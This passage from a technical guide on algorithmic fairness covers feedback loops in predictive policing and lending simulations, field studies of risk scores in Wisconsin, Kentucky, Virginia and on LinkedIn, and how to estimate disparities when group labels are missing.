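| Qualified applicants, year two | 300 | 100 |
| Of these, received a loan | 150 (50%) | 50 (50%) |
| Two-year true positive rate | 230 of 400 (57.5%) | 290 of 400 (72.5%) |

The disparity is zero in each year and 15 percentage points over both. Srinivasan identifies this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup changes when someone pools the subgroups. A group's two-year rate is a weighted average,

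R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂,

where r₁ and r₂ are the yearly rates and w₁ and w₂ are the shares of the group's qualified applicants who applied in each year. Three quarters of group A's applied in the strict year, but only a quarter of group B's did. The disparity is the difference in these shares (0.5) multiplied by the difference between the yearly rates (0.3). It would disappear if the bank were equally strict in both years, or if both groups' applications were spread over the years in the same way.

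The bank could not have fixed this disparity in year two without creating another. To bring group A's two-year rate up to 72.5%, it would have had to lend to 70% of group A's qualified applicants that year and only 50% of group B's. An auditor should therefore report both the yearly and the pooled rates. The yearly rates show that the bank treated qualified applicants in both groups alike within each year. The pooled rates show the effect of the bank becoming stricter just when most of group A applied, which needs a separate explanation.

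### How a policing loop runs away

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Ensign and colleagues explained the policing loop with a Pólya urn. In the basic version, as Gohar and colleagues describe it, someone draws a ball and replaces it with two of the same colour, so a colour that becomes more common tends to be drawn more often.

For policing, let red balls stand for neighbourhood A and blue balls for neighbourhood B. Each day the department draws a ball, sends its one officer to that neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour. Suppose the chance of discovering a crime is 30% in A and 20% in B. If patrols were proportional to crime, the officer would go to A on 60% of days.

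If the urn starts half red, 60% of the added balls will be red on average, in line with the crime rates in A and B. But once the urn is 60% red, the officer spends more time in A, and 69% of the added balls are red. When the urn is 80% red, 86% of them are. The share of red among new balls is always higher than the share already in the urn, so the urn approaches 100% red. The officer ends up almost never visiting B, although its crime rate is only a third lower than A's.

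If the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the new balls match the urn's existing mix on average, so the process doesn't correct a skewed starting mix. A department that starts with 15 red balls and 5 blue, based on its old records, can expect to send the officer to A 75% of the time indefinitely. A single run may settle at a quite different split because of chance in the early rounds.

Ensign and colleagues also considered departments that learn of some crimes from residents. With the 30% and 20% rates, the urn settles at 75% red instead of 100% if residents' reports add balls at a quarter of the rate that a permanently stationed officer would. If reports add as many balls as such an officer would, it settles at about 65%, still above the proportional 60%. As one remedy, they proposed counting fewer of the discoveries from places that the police visit often. If the department adds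 a ball only with a probability equal to the chance that the officer would have gone elsewhere, red and blue balls accumulate in the ratio 30 to 20, and patrols settle at 60%.

The urn model assumes that crime rates never change and that patrols neither deter nor displace crime. It explains the mechanism well, but outcomes in a real city may differ.

### The Baltimore simulations

Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, tested the loop with crime records from Baltimore, which began using predictive policing around 2018. They compared three methods:

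- PredPol, a predictive system that borrows from models of earthquake aftershocks. Each crime temporarily raises the predicted risk nearby.
- Short-term hot spots policing, which sends officers where crimes were most concentrated over the past month.
- Long-term hot spots policing, which works the same way but starts with a year of records.

Each simulation covered 300 days from January 1, 2019. Every morning, the method assigned officers to neighbourhoods. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting any given crime there, so two officers together had a 75% chance. The method then learned from the crimes officers detected and, in half of the settings, from a random 40% of all crimes, representing residents' reports. The researchers ran eight settings, with 40 or 400 officers, with or without reports, and with all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and repeated each 20 times.

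On average over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in five settings when measured by share of police, and in six when measured by police relative to crime. But it got worse faster than the other methods on most measures. Its distribution of officers across neighbourhoods became more unequal in all eight settings, compared with six for short-term and three for long-term hot spots policing. By the last day, the long-term method was the most accurate in six settings. A study of the first month could therefore favour PredPol, while a study of several years might favour long-term hot spots policing.

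The comparison with hot spots policing is useful because a city that rejects predictive software must still decide where to send its officers. Much of the debate had compared predictive policing with ideally fair patrols. In Baltimore, hot spots policing, the traditional method, also had feedback loops.

The loop's effect also depended on which crimes PredPol was trained on. Training only on aggravated assaults shifted officers towards Black neighbourhoods, while training on all crimes shifted them towards white neighbourhoods in most settings, contrary to what Lum and Isaac had found in Oakland in 2016. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations.

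The racial gap sometimes shrank, but only when officers were moving towards the group that had fewer police at the start. Semsar and colleagues measured the gap as an absolute difference, so a change from four points more police in Black neighbourhoods to zero looks like an improvement, even if the next step is four points more in white ones. An assessor can avoid this mistake by keeping the sign of the disparity.

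Semsar and colleagues acknowledge that they treated recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened, gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate and ignored any effect of patrols on crime. They describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that shows how much the reporting assumption matters. In it, a model trained on victims' reports predicted too few hotspots in districts where fewer victims report crimes, whatever the true crime rate. The Baltimore results are therefore better evidence about how the methods differ than about which neighbourhoods they would over-police in reality.

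### Aiming for a fair long-run state

Simulation can also help to choose a policy. Earlier work commonly deployed a policy, collected data, revised the policy and repeated this until it stopped changing. Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, object that the decisions made in the meantime affect people. They propose to start from the desired end state and search for one fixed policy under which the population settles there from any starting point. They model people as moving between states with probabilities that depend only on their current state, group and decision (a Markov chain).

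In an invented example, people have either good or poor credit, and each round 20% of those with good credit lose it. In group A, 40% of people with poor credit improve if they get a loan and 10% if they do not. In group B, the figures are 30% and 5%. The goal is for half of each group to have good credit. This requires 20% of those with poor credit to improve each round, to balance the 20% of those with good credit who lose it. The bank achieves this by lending to a third of the poor-credit applicants in group A and 60% of those in group B. If group B starts with 20% in good credit, it reaches 32% after one round, 39% after two and 49% after seven.

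In this calculation, the bank eventually equalises the groups' credit by treating people with the same credit differently by group for as long as the policy lasts. Rateike and colleagues suggest that direct interventions such as subsidies can ease this conflict between equal outcomes and equal treatment. If a subsidy gave people in group B the same chance of improving their credit as people in group A, the bank could lend to a third of poor-credit applicants in both groups.

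*Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) disputes that fairness has an end point. It models college as a scarce resource that helps people move up in society. When neither group has an advantage, the groups are equal on average in the long run, but chance repeatedly separates them for a while. When network effects give one group even a very small advantage, the separation can last. The invented credit model also has some of this randomness. If each group had 100 members whose credit changed independently, the groups would differ by more than seven points about a third of the time after reaching the target. With 10,000 members each, a difference that large would almost never occur. Network effects are more worrying because they link people's fortunes. An institution would need to keep measuring after it reached parity.

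### Two lending results from 2026

*Simulating Eutopia*, from July 2026, lets the lender's decisions affect who applies. Its population has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, whose characteristics come from US census income data. The men start out wealthier. People apply more often if their group is wealthier or has recently received loans. The main results below are averages over ten runs of a learning method that accounts for this response.

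| What the lender maximises | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth gain divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.7 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal true positive rates | 7.44 | 1,087 | 4.0 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |

The penalty for unequal true positive rates achieved little because the lender soon equalised the rates, after which the penalty no longer affected its choices. Men then filed about four times as many applications, so equal approval rates gave them about four times as many loans. The share of women who got a loan in a given period peaked at 5–7% and then fell to 1.8%. An assessment of approval rates at a single point in time would have found almost nothing wrong. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues model a related process in which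 applicants give up after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing what happens to their peers.

These results differ from those of D'Amour and colleagues (2020), who found that equal opportunity widened the credit gap compared with profit maximisation. In *Simulating Eutopia*, the two objectives do about equally badly. The transition rules probably explain much of the difference. In the 2020 model, a default lowers the borrower's score, so lending too freely hurts people. In *Simulating Eutopia*, a borrower who defaults loses no wealth, so an extra loan can never leave anyone worse off. The simulation is a strong argument for tracking applications as well as approvals, but it is weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that lenders should aim for equal wealth, because it leaves out the main danger of lending to people who cannot repay.

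*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, from November 2026, used simulations on the 2003 credit data to show that a fairer policy can also be better for the lender after deployment. Valdrighi and colleagues proved that, for policies that never lower either group's acceptance rate, this happens whenever a disadvantaged applicant at the lender's break-even point would be less costly to the lender after being accepted than after being refused.

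For example, a lender that earns one unit on a repaid loan and loses four on a default expects to break even on someone with an 80% chance of repaying. If that person repays and returns with a 90% chance, the next loan earns 0.5 units on average. If the person defaults, the lender can refuse the next application. The first loan therefore adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 units of expected future profit, while refusing someone who then returns with a lower score adds nothing. If the policy may lower the advantaged group's acceptance rate, the gain on the other group must also outweigh the loss on the advantaged group.

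In *Simulating Eutopia*, by contrast, equalising wealth cost the lender about a third of its profit. The results are compatible because lending to a few more people near the break-even point costs much less than closing a whole wealth gap. A comparison of one round after deployment also does not show whether the lender's gain would last or grow.

### Toy models and sensitivity analysis

All of these simulations depend on transition rules that researchers chose. Zhang and colleagues say they added simulated dynamics to static data because datasets that follow people through repeated decisions were lacking. A critic can fairly object that the results of such a simulation are only its assumptions in another form, and the disagreement over equal opportunity is a good example.

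There are still practical reasons to simulate. *Simulating Eutopia* points out that existing credit data usually come from a single lending rule, and that deliberately testing harmful rules on real borrowers would be unethical and conflict with fair-lending law. ML-fairness-gym's developers recommend using it alongside tests with real data, to find patterns that researchers can then look for in real systems. The urn model, for example, gave later researchers a specific mechanism to look for in cities' crime records.

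A better answer to the critic is to change the assumptions and see which ones affect the result. She, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *FairSense*, built a tool for this. The user lists the choices that a developer controls, such as the lending rule, and the facts that nobody controls, such as how far a default lowers a credit score, with several possible values for each. *FairSense* then:

1. simulates each combination repeatedly, until the average result is stable;
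2. records how far the disparity rose above its starting level;
3. fits a regression to estimate how much of the variation between combinations each choice or fact explains.

In the lending case, which had 768 combinations, the choice of lending rule (profit maximisation or equal opportunity) explained 77% of the variation in how far the approval-rate disparity grew. Profit maximisation kept the disparity lower. The lender's loss on a default, together with its interaction with the lending rule, explained another 17%, and the effect of a default on the borrower's score explained 1.4%.

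In a second case, doctors used predicted risk scores to decide on opioid prescriptions. The type of machine-learning model explained 97% of the variation in how much the gap between men's and women's average scores grew. For predictive policing, the most important factor, at 69%, was the share of crimes that police discovered outside the predicted hotspots, so a police department should measure this share first. The disparity grew less when the share was higher, which agrees with the urn model, where information from places without an officer weakens the feedback loop.

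Sensitivity analysis addresses the objection only for the assumptions and values that the analyst varies. In the lending case, the penalty for a default ranged from 16 to 40 points, whereas Liu and colleagues used 150. Using a wider range, or tracking credit scores instead of approval rates, might well have made that penalty more important. Varying the numbers in a rule also cannot reveal that the rule has the wrong form. If refused applicants stop applying but the simulation doesn't let them, no combination of settings will show the effect.

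### Signs of an untrustworthy simulation

Someone judging a simulation should be wary if:

- The transition rule guarantees the main result. If a default costs borrowers nothing, for instance, the simulation will never find that too much lending hurts them.
- The researchers tried one value for each uncertain quantity, or a range that leaves out plausible values.
- They report one measure of fairness. Loans received and credit scores pointed in opposite directions in the 2020 lending simulation.
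- They report the size of a gap but not which group is ahead.
- The simulation ends while the disparity is still growing or shrinking steadily.
- It has no baseline that represents what the institution would otherwise do.
- Averages conceal very different runs. In *Simulating Eutopia*, one version of the lender ended with an average wealth gap of 208 and a standard deviation of 1,329 over ten runs. Ten absolute gaps could not vary that much around so low an average, so men were probably far ahead in some runs and women in others.
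- Other people cannot rerun it. The makers of ML-fairness-gym ask researchers to publish the settings for the decision rule, environment and measures, along with the random seeds.
- Nobody has compared its output with real records. A lending simulation that starts from a bank's position five years ago should roughly reproduce the bank's default rates and repeat applications since then.

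## Measuring the effects of a system after deployment

A simulation can suggest how a system will affect people, but checking that prediction requires a field study. Long field studies are rare, but researchers have examined a dropout warning system in Wisconsin's schools and risk assessments in the courts of Kentucky and Virginia. In all three states, they found small or uncertain effects on the outcomes officials hoped to improve.

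### Planning the study

A field study needs to measure an outcome in people's lives, such as graduating or finding work, because a model's error rate can rise when the system succeeds. Suppose a school's warning system flags 100 students, 40 of whom would drop out without help. If counsellors keep 20 of those 40 in school, only 20 flagged students drop out, and the predictions look less accurate than they were. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) argues that a high-risk label should be a "self-negating prophecy" of this kind.

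Institutions often lose track of people before the outcome that matters. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, calculated the shares of men and women that the agency shortlisted each year from 2017 to 2022. Yearly rates can show whether a disparity is growing. But the auditors had no data from employers about what happened after shortlisting, so they could not tell whether shortlisted women were as likely as shortlisted men to be hired.

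A study should run long enough to observe the outcome it is meant to measure. Wisconsin, for example, scores students at the start of eighth grade, almost five years before they finish high school. Researchers who stop after one year have to rely on early signs such as attendance, which may improve without any change in graduation. Researchers should also set the study's length before the system launches, so that nobody can end the study when the results look best.

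Before launch, researchers need to record a baseline of each group's outcomes over several years, with the same definitions and group labels that they will use later. A single year is not enough because it can't show whether a gap was already closing. If the gap was closing by a point a year, it will probably keep closing after launch, and researchers may wrongly attribute the change to the system.

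Finally, the study needs a comparison that stands in for what would have happened without the system. Suppose the gap in graduation rates between two groups falls from 15 points to 12 in schools that adopt a warning system, and from 15 to 13 in similar schools that do not. The estimated effect on the disparity is

(12 − 15) − (13 − 15) = −1 point,

and not the 3 points that the adopting schools might report.

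### Four ways to find a comparison

| Design | What researchers compare | What they must assume | What they cannot learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Those who get the system by lottery and those who do not | The two sides don't influence each other, and few people drop out | Effects that appear after the trial ends |
| Staggered rollout | Places that have the system and places still waiting for it | Without the system, both would have followed similar trends | Effects that appear after the last place adopts it |
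| Cut-off comparison (regression discontinuity) | People just above and just below a score that triggers action | Nothing else changes at the cut-off, and nobody adjusts scores to cross it | Effects on people far from the cut-off |
| Before-and-after comparison | The same place before and after launch | Nothing else altered the outcome at that time | Which of several simultaneous changes was responsible |

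Randomised trials require the weakest assumptions, but they are often too short to measure long-term effects. Perdomo and colleagues describe a 2014 trial by the US Department of Education with about 38,000 students in 73 schools in three Midwestern states. A lottery assigned roughly half the schools to adopt an early warning system. After a year, these schools had slightly less chronic absence, but the researchers found no effect on suspensions or the share of students with low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Neither trial lasted long enough to follow a class from eighth grade to graduation.

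Both trials randomised schools instead of students. This avoids having a counsellor who has scores for only half of a class and spends less time on the other half. However, it also makes the estimates less precise. Students in one school share teachers and budgets, so 38,000 students in 73 schools provide much less information than 38,000 students randomised individually.

A staggered rollout is easier to arrange because every place eventually gets the system, but the analysis should compare places that adopt the system only with places that do not have it yet. Suppose the system raises county A's graduation rate by 2 points in the first year and another 2 in the second. County B adopts it in that second year and also gains 2 points. An analyst who uses county A as the comparison sees the same rise in both counties that year and wrongly concludes that the system had no effect in B.

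### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. It uses more than 40 facts about each student, such as test scores, absences and family income, to estimate the student's probability of graduating on time. It also labels each student as high, moderate or low risk. The state advises but does not require schools to deal with high-risk students first.

Perdomo and colleagues had predictions and outcomes for about 215,000 students from four successive eighth-grade classes. The labels predicted on-time graduation well. Almost 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. These figures don't measure whether the labels helped anyone, because high-risk students would have graduated less often even without them.

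To estimate the effect, the researchers compared students within one percentage point of a boundary between labels, in districts that logged on at least once a year. Most students with a predicted probability below about 75.5% were labeled high-risk, and those above about 81.5% were labeled low-risk. Students at 75% and 76% are nearly alike, but only the first gets the high-risk label.

| Change of label | Students near the boundary | Estimated effect on graduating on time | 95% confidence interval |
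|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

The high-risk label may have raised graduation rates considerably or not at all. An increase of 5 percentage points would be large, about the difference between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles for graduation. But the confidence interval implies that the comparison could reliably detect only effects of about 10 points or more. The statewide dataset was large, but fewer than 1% of the students were close enough to the boundary to be included in the comparison. Detecting a 5-point effect with the usual 80% probability would have required nearly four times as many students near the boundary.

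An effect on a disparity is even harder to measure, because researchers must estimate the effect in each group and then take the difference. If the 1,888 students had been split evenly between two groups, the margin of error on that difference would have been about 14 points, twice the margin for the overall effect. Anyone planning a fairness study should therefore calculate the sample size needed to estimate the difference in effects between groups.

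The comparison also measures only the effect of the label, not of the whole system. Schools could see the scores of students on both sides of the boundary, so if the system made counsellors more attentive to everyone, the comparison would not detect it.

Perdomo and colleagues found a disparity in how the system ranked students. Among students with an 80% graduation rate, White students had scores of around 35% and non-White students around 60%. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore reach White students before non-White students who were equally likely to graduate. It is unknown whether this widened the graduation gap, which was already large. In 2019–20, more than 94% of White students graduated on time, compared with 75% of Black students.

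One reason for the uncertainty is that nobody systematically recorded what schools did with the scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state ran the system until 2023 without collecting such data. Even a precise estimate of zero effect would have been hard to interpret, because it could mean that tutoring did not work or that few flagged students received it.

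Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether schools needed individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and within a school, students' own characteristics added little to the prediction. The researchers argue that sending help to whole schools and districts would have raised graduation at least as much. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach would also be easier to act on. Their argument depends on help working equally well for any student who is not already very likely to graduate. If tutoring mainly benefits students who are close to dropping out, individual scores become more valuable. In either case, a study that compares a system only with doing nothing may not reveal a cheaper alternative.

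### Risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia

A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied the law's effects using data on more than a million criminal cases. Judges significantly changed the bail terms they set, but they released only slightly more people before trial, and over time they returned to their earlier habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime rose.

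Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in pretrial detention after accounting for regional differences in trends. Pooling regions can create a disparity that none of them has individually, as pooling years did for the simulated lender. Suppose a rural county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and an urban county has 500 of each. Release rates rise by 10 percentage points for both groups in the rural county and stay the same in the urban one. When the counties are pooled, the release rate rises by 6.4 points for white defendants and 1.7 points for Black defendants.

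Whether to adjust for this depends on its cause. If the rural county was already releasing more people each year, the adjustment removes a trend that the law did not create. If rural judges followed the new law and urban judges ignored it, the wider statewide gap is an effect of the law, and adjusting would hide it. Several years of baseline data for each county would help distinguish the two cases.

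Virginia gives judges a risk score when they sentence people for certain felonies, and recommends alternatives to incarceration for those who score as low-risk. In an early result reported in a Harvard Kennedy School (2019) seminar summary, Stevenson and Doleac found that people who scored just above the low-risk cut-off were 6–7 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated. In the final version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), they found no detectable reduction in incarceration or gain in public safety.

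These results are compatible because a cut-off comparison measures the difference between defendants just above and just below the cut-off, not the change in the overall rate. Suppose that judges incarcerated 60% of defendants before the tool was introduced. Afterwards, they incarcerate 57% of the half who score as low-risk and 63% of the rest. The label makes a difference of 6 points, but the overall rate is still 60%. The tool can still create a disparity between groups that previously had equal incarceration rates. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B score as low-risk, their rates become 59.4% and 60.6%.

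Judges also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. In their 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high predicted risk, consistent with a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. These departures were not simply misuse, because judges consider how much a person deserves blame as well as the risk of reoffending that the tool predicts. In an earlier brief on both states, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) concluded that the effects of these tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

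### Why a predictor is not fair or unfair by itself

Zezulka and Genin (2024) argue in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions* that policies and their effects are just or unjust, and that it often makes no sense to call a predictor fair without knowing how an institution will use it. Their example is a score for the risk of long-term unemployment. Flanders, in Belgium, uses such a score to contact the people at highest risk first. Austria proposed to concentrate support on people with middling job prospects and offer only limited help to those with the worst. A score that overstates women's risk would bring them more help under the Flemish policy but could reduce their help under the Austrian one.

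Zezulka and Genin add that some fairness criteria, such as equalized odds, compare predictions with outcomes that can change once the predictions are used. For example, an employment service uses predictions to decide whom to train, and the training changes the outcomes. They cite a proof by Mishler and Dalmasso that a predictor that satisfies such a criterion on its training data will violate it after deployment.

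This argument is strongest for scores that guide help, where an accurate prediction can still lead to a bad decision. Tests of predictors are still useful, though. Wisconsin's uneven ranking of White and non-White students was a reason for concern before anyone had measured its effects, because the state had already said that schools should start with the students at highest risk. Zezulka and Genin say only that fairness constraints on predictions can make outcomes worse.

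Their method forecasts a policy's effect from records that an agency already has. Let A be a person's gender, X the other recorded facts, D the programme the person enters and Y = 1 long-term unemployment. The rate for a group after the change is

P_post(Y = 1 | A) = Σ P_pre(Y = 1 | A, X, D) × P_pre(X | A) × P_post(D | A, X),

summed over every combination of X and D that can occur under the new policy. The first term is the risk for a particular kind of person in a particular programme. The second is how common that kind of person is in the group. Analysts can estimate both from old records. The third is the chance that the new policy puts such a person in that programme, which analysts have to derive from the proposal.

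Suppose the agency has 30 training places for a group of 100 women and 100 men. Half of the women and a quarter of the men have had a long absence from work, and the rest have recent work experience. Without training, 30% of people with recent experience and 60% of those with a long absence become long-term unemployed. Training lowers these figures to 25% and 45%.

| Who gets the 30 places | Women | Men | Gap |
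|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of everyone | 43.5% | 36.4% | 7.1 points |
| Only people with a long absence | 42.0% | 36.0% | 6.0 points |
| Only people with recent experience | 44.4% | 36.6% | 7.8 points |

The agency could use the same accurate predictions for either of the last two policies, but one narrows the gap and the other widens it.

The forecast is valid only if:

- the records include everything that influenced both the choice of programme and the outcome;
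- the new policy does not put any kind of person in a programme that such people never entered before;
- each programme remains as effective as it was, even if many more people take it;
- the policy does not change who becomes unemployed later.

The last condition rules out feedback loops, so the forecast covers only one round. The condition about records is hard to meet when caseworkers judge people in interviews. If a caseworker gives training to people who seem motivated, and the records don't capture motivation, the training will look more effective than it is.

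Zezulka and Genin applied the method to 64,296 people who registered as unemployed in German-speaking Switzerland in 2003, using half to build the models and half to test policies. The results below assume that caseworkers start with the people at highest risk and give each person the available programme with the greatest estimated benefit.

| | Women in long-term unemployment | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
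| Existing practice | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 points |
| Ordinary risk scores | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 points |
| Scores that satisfy equal opportunity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 points |
| Ordinary scores, five times as many places | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 points |
| Equal-opportunity scores, five times as many places | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 points |

The fairness constraint made women's scores look more like men's. This understated women's risk, so fewer of them got places in effective programmes. With existing capacity, however, the constraint left women only half a point worse off, and both groups still did better than under existing practice. The number of places had a much larger effect than the constraint. A difference as small as half a point is weak evidence, because Zezulka and Genin did not account for uncertainty in the estimated benefits.

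The choice between the Flemish and Austrian approaches mattered far less in the Swiss data than in the earlier invented example. With existing capacity, the two gaps were 3.2 and 3.4 points, and overall long-term unemployment was 38.6% under both approaches.

### Repeated searches on LinkedIn

Outsiders can measure a company's system repeatedly, although they cannot assign it by lottery. Behzad, Devic and colleagues did this with the tool that recruiters use to find candidates on LinkedIn (*An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, 2026). Between December 2024 and May 2025 they collected rankings of about 26,000 people from 78 searches, and repeated most of the searches on five consecutive days. They inferred gender mainly from first names, and the results matched manual labels for 95% of the 5,700 profiles they checked.

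LinkedIn had reported its own results years earlier in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019), which described a step that reorders candidates so that each gender's share near the top matches its share of all the search results. According to the company's figures, the worse-represented gender's share of the top 100 rose on average from about 77% of its target to about 99%.

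The auditors tested that claim on the 12 searches with the most complete data. Representation was significantly worse than LinkedIn's figure at every cut-off from the top 25 to the top 100. Women were scarcest in the first 25 places, and the imbalance had mostly disappeared by about the 75th. The imbalance was therefore greatest among the candidates recruiters are most likely to see, because recruiters start at the top and may never reach the third page. The comparison is not exact, because LinkedIn may have changed the system since 2019 and the auditors' cheaper subscription hid candidates who were too distant from the account holder.

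Repeating the searches added a measure that a single ranking cannot provide. The churn rate is the share of a group's members in the top results on one day who are missing from them on a later day:

churn = (members in the top k on day 1 but not on the later day) ÷ (members in the top k on day 1).

In the top 25 and the top 50, women's churn rate averaged about 7 percentage points higher than men's. The difference was statistically significant, and women's departures were less regular from day to day.

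A company could match gender shares perfectly every day and still have this disparity. Suppose a search lists ten men and ten women each day. Between Monday and Friday, two of the men and five of the women drop out and are replaced by others of the same gender. Daily assessments would show equal representation, but eight of Monday's men would still be listed on Friday, compared with five of Monday's women. A recruiter who returns to the search on Friday is therefore more likely to see a given man again than a given woman.

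Higher churn does not necessarily harm women as a group. In the example, recruiters see 15 different women during the week and only 12 different men. The effect on women depends on whether recruiters contact people the first time they see them or only after several appearances. The auditors had no data on contacts or hires, and they could not tell whether someone left the ranking because of a new job or because LinkedIn reordered the list. A longer audit would need that information. The extended version (2025) acknowledges that five days of searches may not represent longer periods.

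### What goes wrong during a long study

Staff may ignore or override the system. Garrett and Monahan found in *Judging Risk* that Virginia's judges varied widely in their use of risk assessments and were divided over whether to use them at all. Call screeners for the child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, can also depart from its scores. Researchers should keep cases where staff override the tool in the analysis. If judges mostly follow the tool in easy cases, analyzing only the cases where they follow it will overstate its benefit, because some of the good results would have happened anyway. Researchers should measure the effect of introducing the tool as staff actually use it. To support this, the institution should record each score, recommendation and decision, and the reason for any departure from the recommendation.

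The institution may also replace the model. Wisconsin trained new models every year, so the estimate for four classes combines the effects of several models. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on older data, from students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. If the warnings worked, some of those students graduated because of them, and the new model would predict lower risk for similar students. Researchers can record which version produced each score, but they should also decide in advance whether they are evaluating one model or the whole practice of scoring and retraining.

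Other policies and events can change the outcome. The last two classes in the Wisconsin study graduated during the COVID-19 pandemic, which would have badly distorted a before-and-after comparison. The pandemic distorted the cut-off comparison less because students on both sides of each cut-off lived through it. If a court introduces a risk score and new bail rules on the same day, their effects are hard to separate. The court could instead introduce them at different times in different counties so that researchers could measure each effect separately.

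People may leave the data, sometimes because of the system. Suppose that 80 of 100 students flagged by a warning system will graduate, and the warnings lead ten of the other 20 to transfer to schools outside the state's records. The graduation rate among the remaining 90 is 89%, so the system appears to have raised graduation by 9 percentage points, although nobody's outcome has changed. Researchers can reduce this error by counting everyone who was present at the start and looking for the missing people in other records. They should also compare departures by group, because groups can have equal graduation rates among those who stay even when one has lost more students.

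### Field results and the models' predictions

The field studies contradict a common assumption in the models, that the institution follows its own rule. In the lending simulations, everyone above the cut-off gets a loan. If Virginia's judges had followed the recommendations as strictly, crossing the low-risk cut-off would have changed almost every sentence at the boundary, rather than the observed 6 or 7 in 100. A model of an advisory tool should therefore include the share of decisions that the tool changes. If staff act on a new cut-off for only a quarter of the people it affects, and that quarter is typical of the whole group, the immediate effect will be a quarter of the forecast.

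The effects also faded in both court systems, whereas effects in the policing and lending simulations often grew. This doesn't refute the simulations, because judges made the final decision and could return to old habits. When a bank approves loans automatically, no one is in a position to do that, so evidence from advisory tools is of little use for estimating how strong a feedback loop would be in an automated system.

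The best-known predictions about fairness criteria remain untested in the field. None of the studies in Wisconsin, Kentucky or Virginia compared a system with a fairness constraint to one without. The LinkedIn audit examined a system that probably had such a constraint, but it tracked people's positions in a list rather than their careers. The field experiment with randomly assigned loans measured how a loan affects a marginal borrower, which is one part of the lending models. It did not measure what happens when a bank adopts demographic parity or equal opportunity.

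No published study appears to make this comparison directly. A bank could run one by randomly assigning branches to lend with or without an equal-opportunity constraint, then following the credit scores, debts and later applications of everyone who applied, including those it refused. For policing, a city could randomly choose districts and correct there for the extra crimes that patrols discover. It would need a measure of crime that does not depend on patrols, such as a survey of victims. Zezulka and Genin's forecast is also untested, since Swiss caseworkers still assigned programmes at their own discretion when the work was published. Zezulka and Genin recommend that agencies introducing such a policy assign some people at random, so that researchers can later measure its effects.

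## Estimating a disparity when group labels or outcomes are missing

Evaluators often have to measure a disparity without knowing everyone's group or outcome. The LinkedIn auditors, for instance, had to infer gender from first names. Any single estimate then depends on an assumption about the people whose data are missing, and a different assumption can reverse the result.

### Dropping, imputing, bounding or linking

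Suppose an employer's software selects 80 of 200 applicants in group A for interview and 70 of 200 in group B. Another 200 applicants left the question about their group blank, and the software selected 60 of them. An evaluator has four main options:

- Drop the unlabelled applicants. This assumes that, within each group, the software selected labelled and unlabelled applicants at the same rate.
- Impute their groups from other information, such as names. This usually assumes that a person's group has no further connection with selection once the evaluator has taken that information into account.
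- Calculate bounds, which are the largest and smallest disparities that the data allow. This can be done with no assumption about the unlabelled applicants, but the range may be too wide to be useful.
- Link the records to another source, such as a voter register. This assumes that the matches are correct, that both sources define the groups in the same way, and that people who can be matched resemble those who can't.

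If the evaluator drops the unlabelled applicants, the selection rates are 40% and 35%, a ratio of 0.875. This passes the four-fifths rule, under which US employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. But the data cast some doubt on the assumption that unlabelled applicants had the same selection rates as labelled members of their groups. If they had, the software would have selected 35–40% of them. It selected 30%, although chance could explain a difference of that size among 200 people.

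The worst case for group B is that all 60 selected applicants without labels belong to group A and all 140 rejected applicants without labels belong to group B. Group A's selection rate is then 140 of 260 (54%) and group B's is 70 of 340 (21%), a ratio of about 0.38. In the opposite case, group A's rate is 80 of 340 (24%) and group B's is 130 of 260 (50%). These cases bound the disparity between 33 percentage points in group A's favour and 26 in group B's.

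Further assumptions narrow the range:

| What the evaluator assumes about the unlabelled applicants | Possible ratio of B's rate to A's |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.38 to 2.13 |
| Half belong to each group | 0.50 to 1.63 |
| Half belong to each group, and the two halves' selection rates differ by at most 10 points | 0.83 to 1.00 |

Only the last range passes the four-fifths rule throughout. The employer's result therefore depends on whether the evaluator can justify the 10-point limit, for example with data from a similar employer that has complete labels.

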